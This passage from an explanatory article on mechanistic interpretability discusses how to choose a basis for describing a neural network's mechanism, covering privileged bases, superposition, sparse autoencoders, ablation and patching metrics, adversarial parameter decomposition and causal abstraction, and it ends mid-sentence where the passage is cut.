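# How to decide which basis reveals a neural network's real mechanism

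## What is a basis, and why does the choice matter?

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing intermediate lists of numbers, called activation vectors. These change with the input, while the weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies activations and weights to work out what procedure a trained network carries out. Researchers first have to break the network into parts, which aren't labeled. A basis, in the loose sense used here, is the set of units in which a researcher chooses to describe the activations or weights. A textbook basis has exactly as many members as the space has dimensions, but interpretability researchers often use sets with many more, which also count as bases here.

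An example adapted from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of basis matters. Let A, B and C stand for 1, 2 and 3, and encode a pair of letters as two numbers in order, so that CA becomes (3, 1). Each coordinate then gives one letter. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves CA to (1.41, 2.83), CB to (0.71, 3.54) and CC to (0, 4.24), and neither coordinate corresponds to a single letter any more. The rotation destroys no information, since a later layer can undo it with one matrix multiplication. But a person who inspects the new coordinates one at a time would instead find that the first is zero exactly when the two letters match. That is true of the code, but it may not describe anything the network does.

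McCoy and colleagues conclude that if we make wrong assumptions about a network's basic units, "our analyses will be doomed". The same problem arises in full-scale language models, where researchers disagree about how the models do arithmetic. The method looks like a collection of special-case rules when they study single neurons, and like a tidier algorithm when they study other units.

### Inside a transformer

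Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds a result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and the results of all earlier layers.

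Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions, through several heads that work in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual-stream vector $x$ by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's width:

$$h = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad m = W_{out}\,h$$

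The entries of $h$ are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as residual stream dimensions. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many recent models instead use a gated MLP, where each neuron is the product of two values computed from the input, $\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$. Such a neuron can take large negative or positive values, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts it as two units, one for each sign.

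A direction is a line through the space of activation vectors. The dot product of the activation with a unit vector along that line measures how much of the direction is present. A neuron is the special case where the unit vector has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Several directions span a subspace.

### Why some coordinates are special

Suppose two linear maps follow one another, so that $y = BAx$, and let $R$ be any rotation. Since $R^{T}R$ is the identity,

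$$y = (BR^{T})(RA)\,x$$

If $R$ is a rotation, a network with weights $RA$ and $BR^{T}$ computes exactly the same function as one with weights $A$ and $B$, because $R^{T}R = I$. The vector between the two layers has different coordinates in each network. Since the function is the same whichever coordinates are used, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself.

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes, provided the weights are adjusted to match, because layers read and write the stream through linear maps. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They gave a small transformer a normalisation step that treats all rotated coordinate systems alike, then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose.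 The rotation changed the test loss, which was about 3.02 nats at baseline, by less than changing the random seed at the start of training does.

This argument fails if a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate between the two maps. Suppose $h = (1, -1)$ and we use the same 45-degree turn as before. ReLU gives (1, 0), which the turn carries to (0.71, 0.71). In the opposite order, the turn carries $h$ to (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. A later matrix cannot repair this difference in general, because the two orders can lose different information. If $h = (-2, 1)$, applying ReLU first gives (0, 1), but turning first gives (−2.12, −0.71), which ReLU sets to zero. The only changes of coordinates that give the same result before or after ReLU are reorderings and rescalings by positive numbers, so the architecture itself distinguishes the neuron basis from other bases.

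Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues list only three places where a transformer has one: the tokens, the attention patterns and the MLP activations.

In trained models, some residual-stream coordinates do stand out, with values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. In 2023 experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 dimensions, although nothing in the forward computation required them. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Models they trained with random rotations built in had no such outliers and performed just as well. So a coordinate can stand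 out without being a unit the network depends on.

### Why a privileged basis may still be unreadable

The nonlinearity is a reason meaningful quantities might line up with neurons, but it doesn't force them to. Often they don't, and the standard explanation is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", though there is no agreed definition.

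Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the model stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was rarely active, the model stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

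Overlapping feature directions interfere with each other. If two directions have a dot product of 0.2, one feature at full strength looks like the other at a fifth of its strength. But rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU with a negative offset can cut off small false signals, so overlap is often worthwhile. In a network with overlapping features, a neuron takes part in several features and responds to unrelated inputs. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

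It is less clear now than in 2022 how bad this is in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well an observer can tell apart the inputs that activate different units in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. Single neurons did about as well as units from a learned dictionary on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse over the full range. Neurons were also clearly weak on narrow features. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best learned unit fired on the phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. A neuron may therefore have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, so whether neurons are interpretable is a poor yes-or-no question.

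### The candidate units

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers have used to explain neural networks. Layers are few and easy to test, but each contains so much that knowing one matters explains little. Attention heads are finer-grained, though most do several jobs. Neurons are finer still, and researchers can test them one by one, but $n$ neurons form $2^n$ sets, which is too many to test exhaustively. There are infinitely many directions and subspaces that do not align with neurons, so researchers have to find them by optimisation, which adds parameters that were not in the original network.

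The most common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises error in the rebuilt vector and, in some way, the use of many directions at once. A transcoder has much the same form, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it as taking an MLP's input and approximating the MLP's output, so it models the MLP's computation as well as its activity. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to the output in proportion to that activation.

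These dictionaries sometimes overlap with the neuron basis. Across 13 publicly released transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that close to half of the features active in late layers were near-copies of single neurons, with matching encoder and decoder directions. Such copies were much less common in early layers.

Parameter components divide up the weights rather than the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires them to add up to the network's original weights and aims for the network to need as few of them as possible on any one input. The simplest such piece of a weight matrix is a product $uv^{T}$, which measures how much of $v$ is in the input and adds that much of $u$ to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes this as reading one direction and writing another.

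Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They say that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, which makes it hard to trace the transcoder's explanation back to the weights and nonlinearities that perform the computation. They decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

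### Three things called "neurons"

Papers on this subject use "neuron" for entries of the MLP's hidden activations $h$, the MLP's output $m$, and the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single coordinate of an activation vector. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues reserve it for coordinates of a privileged basis. Their definition includes the entries of $h$ but not those of $m$ or the residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of those two vectors separately.

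Whether "neuron" refers to a hidden activation or an MLP output affects experimental results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were hidden activations than when they were MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons that found neurons far worse than SAE features had used the outputs, so anyone who reads that neurons make a poor basis should check which vector the experiment used. Below, "neuron" without a qualifier means an entry of $h$.

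### What "real mechanism" could mean

A circuit is a subset of a network's units, and the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the cause of some behaviour. Researchers can test this proposal with two interventions, ablation and patching. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its value to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Patching runs the network on one input but replaces a unit's value with its value on a different input.

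These tests matter because a description can be accurate without being about the mechanism. Suppose the rest of the network in the rotated letter-pair example uses only the first letter. The first rotated coordinate would still show whether the letters match, and a classifier trained on it would detect double letters perfectly, but it would be describing a pattern in the data that the network doesn't use. Patching the whole vector for CA into a run on CC would remove the match without changing the output, because both pairs begin with C. A description can also match a network's outputs without matching how it computes them, just as two programs can sort a list identically by different steps.

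The real mechanism is the set of parts that the network causally uses to get from input to output. Mueller and colleagues similarly use the word to mean a causal chain from input to output. Interventions can still mislead us about which parts the network uses. In the letter example, setting the first rotated coordinate to zero on CA makes the network read the first letter as B, because both rotated coordinates carry part of that letter. A careless experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network relies on detecting double letters.

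Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence shows. By their account, an SAE supplies a sparse basis that reconstructs the activations well, but this doesn't show that the basis is unique. Similarly, an ablation shows that removing something changed the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the mechanism lies only there. A deeper doubt is whether networks other than toy models have "ground truth" mechanisms at all. Bushnaq and colleagues, who are looking for such mechanisms, concede in a footnote that their search assumes they exist.

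Researchers have repeatedly proposed five standards for choosing between bases. The first is completeness under ablation and patching, which means that the chosen units account for the behaviour, so it survives when everything else is removed and collapses when they are removed. The second is sparsity, which means that few units are active at once or that a small circuit is enough. The third is description length, which favours the basis in which the whole explanation takes the fewest bits to state. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies this idea to pieces of the weights. The fourth is robustness, which means that the same units reappear in the same roles on new inputs and after retraining from a different random start. The fifth is predictive success, which means that a researcher can use the units to predict an intervention's effect before anyone has tried it.

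## What should ablation and patching show before a basis is accepted?

Ablation and patching can show whether a network uses the units in a description. Researchers usually apply them to a circuit and sum up the result in two numbers, faithfulness and completeness. Both are calculated from a measure $m$ of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. After "The parents", the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" should be large and positive.

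Write $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with every unit ablated. $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\bar{C}$ is the model with only the circuit ablated. Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where each $m$ is an average over test prompts. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6 and the rest of the model alone scores 0.4, then faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The second name is confusing, because a low number is good: it means that the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour by itself.

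The subtraction matters when the ablated model still favours one answer. If the fully ablated model scored 1 and the other scores stayed the same, faithfulness would be 2.6/3, or about 0.87, and completeness would be −0.6/3, or −0.2. Both measures can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

A circuit needs to score well on both faithfulness and completeness. Suppose two separate groups of units can each produce the behaviour. A circuit containing only one group is faithful, but ablating it changes little because the other group still produces the behaviour, so completeness is close to 1, a poor score. If a circuit contains only one link of a long chain, ablating it destroys the behaviour, so completeness is 0, the best score. But that link cannot produce the behaviour alone, so the circuit is not faithful.

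A drop in performance also needs a control, since removing enough of anything will damage a model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports one for indirect object identification, where the model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Cutting a circuit's edges, the connections between its units, left a median accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges.

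### The value that replaces the unit

Neither score means much until the experimenter specifies the value given to an ablated unit. A unit's activation on an input $x$ is its average plus a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to compare two common choices. Setting the unit to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its average removes only the deviation. Patching in the value from another input, which many papers call resample ablation, replaces the deviation with that input's deviation and keeps whatever the two inputs have in common.

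Suppose a unit has the value 5 on a singular sentence, 7 on the matching plural sentence and 6 on average. On the singular sentence, zero ablation changes the unit's value by 5, mean ablation by 1 and patching in the plural value by 2. If later layers only work when the unit is near 6, zero ablation will ruin the output even if the difference between 5 and 7 has no effect on those layers.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. It lists two further options. Optimal ablation uses whatever constant keeps the model's loss lowest, and Gaussian noising adds random noise to the input embeddings. Mean ablation often separated one group of attention heads from another only weakly in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, and the main results there use zero ablation.

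Patching and zero ablation measure different quantities, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance, because a compiler had written its weights from a short program. The program outputs, at each position, the fraction of earlier characters that are "x". The model uses one of the network's edges only for each token's position, which is the same for every input. Patching replaces that information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge seem essential. Three automatic methods that searched for circuits by patching had appeared to make mistakes on this network, but Miller and colleagues found that their results exactly matched the circuit that patching implies.

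The choice of ablation partly determines which task is being explained. For the sentence about John and Mary, zero ablation is suitable if the explanation should include what makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences is suitable if that is taken for granted and the aim is to explain how the model picks the right name.

The practical effects are large. The researchers who first described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they used mean ablation on whole components at selected token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. Ablating edges instead of components raised the median score to well over 100%. Scores fell when they used patching instead of mean ablation, or when they ablated at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores below 0%,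 meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a much higher score than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's.

A circuit can also match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. In the same experiments, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

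Newer circuits can also depend on the values used to replace ablated activations. *Circuit Condensation* used patching to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, then retested them with mean ablation. Circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, but one in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92. Overall, the results were consistent with sensitivity growing as more edges are ablated. This is a problem because the smallest circuits look the most impressive but also depend the most on the replacement values.

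Scores also depend on what the experimenter leaves intact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They defined each circuit as a set of edges. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in it, not only the edges the search selected. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

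Anyone comparing two bases should therefore use the same ablation for both, then check whether the ranking holds under a different one. Arora and colleagues did this when they compared neurons with SAE features. They used mean ablation for the main experiments and repeated part of the comparison with zero ablation, which gave the same overall ranking.

### What a dictionary leaves out

An SAE only approximates the vector it describes. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, then, leaving aside a constant offset,

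$$x = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

where the error term $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary missed. If the activation is (3, 1) and the SAE's sum is (2.8, 1.1), the error is (0.2, −0.1). A small error isn't necessarily harmless, because the network computes with the full vector and may rely on the missing part.

Neurons leave no error. The hidden vector $h$ is exactly the sum of each neuron's value times its own coordinate direction.

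A circuit experiment with an SAE must either ablate the error term or allow it in the circuit. Arora and colleagues followed an earlier benchmark and treated the error as one more unit, which could enter the circuit if its estimated effect on the output was large enough. If the experimenter ablates the error, the circuit may fall short of faithfulness 1 even when it includes every feature. If the error stays, the circuit contains an entire uninterpreted vector that counts as a single unit.

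Arora and colleagues call neuron bases more faithful, partly because they have no error term. This is a practical advantage, but it is weak evidence about which units the network uses, because every full set of coordinates has it. The rotated coordinates in the letter-pair example rebuild each vector perfectly, and a random rotation of an MLP's neurons would too. In any such basis, a circuit that keeps every unit has faithfulness 1 by definition, so the test starts to distinguish between these bases only when the experimenter ablates most of the units. Low error is harder to achieve with an SAE than with neurons, because an SAE has to rebuild the vector from a few directions at a time.

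One remedy is to score faithfulness at every circuit size. A public benchmark that Arora and colleagues also used averages $|1 - \text{Faithfulness}|$ over circuits that contain from none to all of the model's edges. Zero is the best score, and overshooting the model counts against a circuit as much as undershooting it by the same amount.

Errors matter more when a dictionary replaces several layers at once, because each replacement receives input that earlier replacements have distorted. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with transcoders for all four MLPs of their small language model, training the transcoders to match the model's final output. Transcoders trained on undistorted inputs raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on such inputs, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained one another's errors. Those trained on distorted inputs raised the loss by about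 1.6 to 2.2 when tested on undistorted ones, apparently because they had learned to correct for errors in earlier layers, which the original MLPs never have to do. Good reconstruction in one setting can therefore come from the wrong computation.

### Removable in every combination

Experimenters measure a circuit's faithfulness with a single intervention, ablating everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues argue for a much stricter requirement. If some components are unimportant on an input, removing any combination of them, to any degree, should leave the output roughly unchanged.

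Suppose a model's output on some input is 5, and a proposed circuit leaves out two components that add +2 and −2 to it. Removing both leaves the output at 5, so the circuit passes the ordinary test. But removing only the +2 component gives 3, and removing only the −2 component gives 7, so both are important on this input under the stricter requirement.

One might reply that a pair with no net effect has no place in the explanation. The trouble starts when somebody combines explanations. Suppose that on a second input the network needs the +2 component but not its partner. A combined list of important components then includes +2 and omits −2, and a model built from that list outputs 7 on the first input when it should output 5. In general, if the set of components $S_1$ explains the output on $x_1$ and $S_2$ explains the output on $x_2$, we want

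$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

and the same for $x_2$. Without this property, explanations of single inputs won't add up to an explanation of the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the danger with a lookup table. For every training input $x$, they choose a set of weights $\theta_x$ that gives the model's output on $x$, and label it important only on $x$. They then add one leftover component, labelled unimportant everywhere, so that the total equals the network's real weights. This decomposition uses only one component on each training input, and it reproduces the model's output exactly when the experimenter ablates all the supposedly unimportant components together.

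But this decomposition explains nothing, because anyone could build it from the model's outputs without looking inside the network, and it is useless on a new input. The stricter requirement rules it out. The component $\theta_{x_2}$ is supposed to be unimportant on input $x_1$, so leaving it in should not change the output, but a network with weights $\theta_{x_1} + \theta_{x_2}$ will generally compute something else.

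### How VPD works

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) builds this requirement into training. The abbreviation is VPD because APD already stood for attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD's successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), needed less compute and tested components with random partial ablations. The APD and SPD papers dealt mainly with toy models.

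VPD first writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition. The remainder, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$, is whatever the sum misses. VPD treats it as unimportant on every input, and training pushes it towards zero.

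A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token position. For subcomponent $c$, it outputs a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay intact, and 0 means that removing some or all of it should make no difference. This second network is bigger than the one under study, with eight layers and a width of 2,048 compared with four layers and a width of 768.

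Importance sets the range of ablations that a subcomponent must tolerate. For each subcomponent, VPD picks a mask between $g_c$ and 1:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

VPD then replaces $W$ with $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^{T}$, plus a masked share of the remainder. Each mask $m_c$ can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, so a component with $g_c = 1$ is kept in full, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be removed completely, partly or not at all. The masked model runs on the same text, and VPD measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and the original model's, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

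There are too many combinations of $r_c$ to try them all, so VPD chooses some at random. It finds others, called adversarial masks, by using gradient ascent to try to maximise the divergence.

The +2 and −2 components show why random masks aren't enough. If both have importance 0, their joint contribution is $2m_A - 2m_B$. Its average size is about 0.67 under random masks, but an adversary can make it 2. With 100 such pairs, random contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 8. An adversary can give them all the same sign and reach 200.

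Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence under the worst masks the optimiser finds | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High importance values, through the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
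| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

The weights multiply quantities of very different sizes, so their ratios don't show which terms matter most. The reconstruction terms conflict with the minimality terms. Lowering $g_c$ reduces the minimality penalty but gives the adversary a wider range of masks, so $g_c$ can stay low only where removing the subcomponent does little damage. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a plain count of important subcomponents. The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues chose its form largely by trial and error, though they also give a partial justification based on description length.

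VPD only partly avoids the problem of choosing a replacement value for activations, although Bushnaq and colleagues say it avoids the problem because it ablates weights. Setting $m_c$ to 0 removes $U_c(V_c^{T}x)$ from the matrix's output, which is the same as zero ablation of a unit whose activation is $V_c^{T}x$. If a subcomponent supplies a constant that later layers need, it will count as important on every input, just as the edge carrying token positions did under zero ablation in the compiled network.

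### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, had nonzero importance at a token position.

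The next table gives the loss for different masks when the remainder is left out. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
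| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with $g_c$ above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| $g_c$ itself as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with $g_c$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original model had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the subcomponents VPD marks as important miss a good deal of what the model learned late. An earlier experiment that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features recovered 10% by the same measure. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such comparisons assume training was similarly efficient for the two models.

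If training had included the loss with $g_c$ as the mask, reconstruction for that row would have been almost perfect, but this wouldn't have shown that the subcomponents captured more of the computation. The lookup table also scores perfectly on that kind of test. The main evidence for the subcomponents is the result under adversarial masks, which is much harder to game.

VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whether its inputs were distorted or undistorted. In the same test, transcoders did badly outside their training conditions, but the best ones still did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for.

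The decomposition is less convincing under adversarial masks, which were not used for any of the losses in the table. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats (natural-log units). So 160 steps are enough to find ablations of supposedly unimportant parts that make the model worse than uniform guessing.

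Bushnaq and colleagues also studied a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, using the importance values directly as masks. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. These formed two readable pathways, one carrying femaleness forward from "princess" and the other detecting the verb "lost" and favouring a pronoun after it. Random masks on the other subcomponents raised the probability further, to 0.969, but optimising those masks adversarially for four steps brought it below 0.0005. A search that used random masks gave a set of 14 subcomponents, which failed just as badly under adversarial optimisation.

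When the search included adversarial masks, the set grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Many of the extra subcomponents probably suppress rival words. The six in the small set push the model towards "her" but don't suppress pathways that lead to other predictions, which may be why that set beat the full model.

In a later summary, Bushnaq and colleagues say that this casts doubt on subnetworks found by most other methods, since those methods use random ablations or remove as much as they can at once. The criticism is fair when a paper presents a small circuit as a full account of a behaviour, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that a few units are enough to produce it. The same six subcomponents also led to "her" after "The lady lost".

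### How much robustness is enough

Requiring robustness to every possible ablation may be too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that are idle on a given input still add a little interference to the output. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.3 in size, which the network can tolerate. If an adversary removes only the negative contributions, the total becomes about 5 and the output changes. Under this requirement, all 1,000 idle circuits would count as important, although the network isn't using them in any ordinary sense.

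Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find systematic faults in a decomposition, where one choice of masks does damage on many inputs. So when they evaluate VPD, they require the adversary to use the same values of $r_c$ for every text in a batch, which makes it hard to exploit noise on one input. The divergences above come from this restricted adversary, working on 128 sequences at once, so interference on single inputs is unlikely to explain the jump to 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues list poor robustness as a limitation that they expect better methods to reduce.

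The princess prompt was only one input, so they couldn't use this safeguard. Instead, they limited the adversary to subcomponents that already had some importance on the prompt and gave the others random masks. This helps, but the collapse of the six-part explanation is still weaker evidence than a failure across a whole batch would be.

The test may also be too strict because it treats each rank-one piece separately. If two pieces form a single mechanism, there may be no reason to remove one without the other, but whenever both are unimportant, VPD also requires the output to be preserved when only one is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes much trouble in practice.

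Bushnaq and colleagues suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biological text. The edited model should behave as before on everything else. This set of removals is very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, the model's behavior would get worse only on that input. A decomposition that survives such edits could be good enough for the purpose even if a long adversarial search can still break it. Bushnaq and colleagues set no threshold, and say they don't yet have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

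## Can causal tests single out one basis?

Ablation and patching can show that a network uses certain units. Researchers usually also want to say what the units compute, for example that one subspace stores whether to carry a 1 in addition. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. Under this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. In practice, a great many bases can pass this test, so passing it doesn't settle which basis to use.

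### Matching an algorithm to a network

A standard example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is yes for square, square, circle, circle and for square, star, circle, moon, but no for square, square, circle, moon. One algorithm computes $B_1$, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and $B_2$, which is the same for the second pair. It answers yes when $B_1 = B_2$.

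On square, square, circle, moon, the algorithm has $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$. If we replace $B_2$ with its value on an input whose second pair matches, $B_2$ becomes 1 and the algorithm's answer changes to yes. To test the network, we make the corresponding patch and check whether its answer also changes to yes. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such patches, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

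What counts as the corresponding patch depends on an alignment map, $\phi$. This is an invertible function that turns an activation vector $h$ into an equally long list of numbers. The researcher assigns some of those numbers to $B_1$ and others to $B_2$, and can leave the rest unassigned. Patching $B_2$ then means

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with its } B_2 \text{ entries taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

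where the base is the input being run and the source is the input that supplies the new value. Choosing $\phi$ amounts to choosing a basis. If $\phi$ leaves $h$ unchanged, the units are single neurons or groups of them. If it is a rotation, they are directions or subspaces, and if it is non-linear they can be curved regions of activation space.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network for a version of this task with numeric inputs. Two of its neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they represent $B_1$ without any rotation. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this directly. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but they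 could after rotating a hidden layer. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent until the patched network gives the algorithm's answers.

Passing a causal test is informative only if a wrong algorithm, or a network that can't do the task, would have failed under every map the search could try. The rotated directions passed where the neurons failed, but that alone doesn't show that the test picked out a basis.

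### With no limits on the map, any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that passing a causal test is uninformative when $\phi$, the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, every network that solves a task then counts as implementing every algorithm for that task.

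The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The network must be injective on inputs, meaning that different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer. It must also be surjective on outputs, meaning that in every layer, for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the later layers produce that answer. The theorem also requires that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, that the network has enough room to give each variable its own place, and that it solves the task. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely satisfy the injectivity condition at random initialisation.

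The proof builds $\phi$ layer by layer. It first assigns a code to each activation vector that occurs on a real input, chosen so that any single entry of the code identifies the vector. For example, the base input might get the code (1, 1, 1) and the source input (2, 2, 2). Whichever entry we assign to $B_2$ then determines the value of $B_2$, because that entry identifies the whole input.

Patching the second entry gives (1, 2, 1), which isn't the code of any real input, so we can still choose which activation vector it stands for. We can tell from the mixed code which inputs were combined, work out the algorithm's output, and pick an unused activation vector that makes the network produce that output. Surjectivity guarantees that such a vector exists. The network passes every test, but only because we wrote the correct outputs into $\phi$. The lookup table that VPD's stricter ablation test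 rules out works in much the same way.

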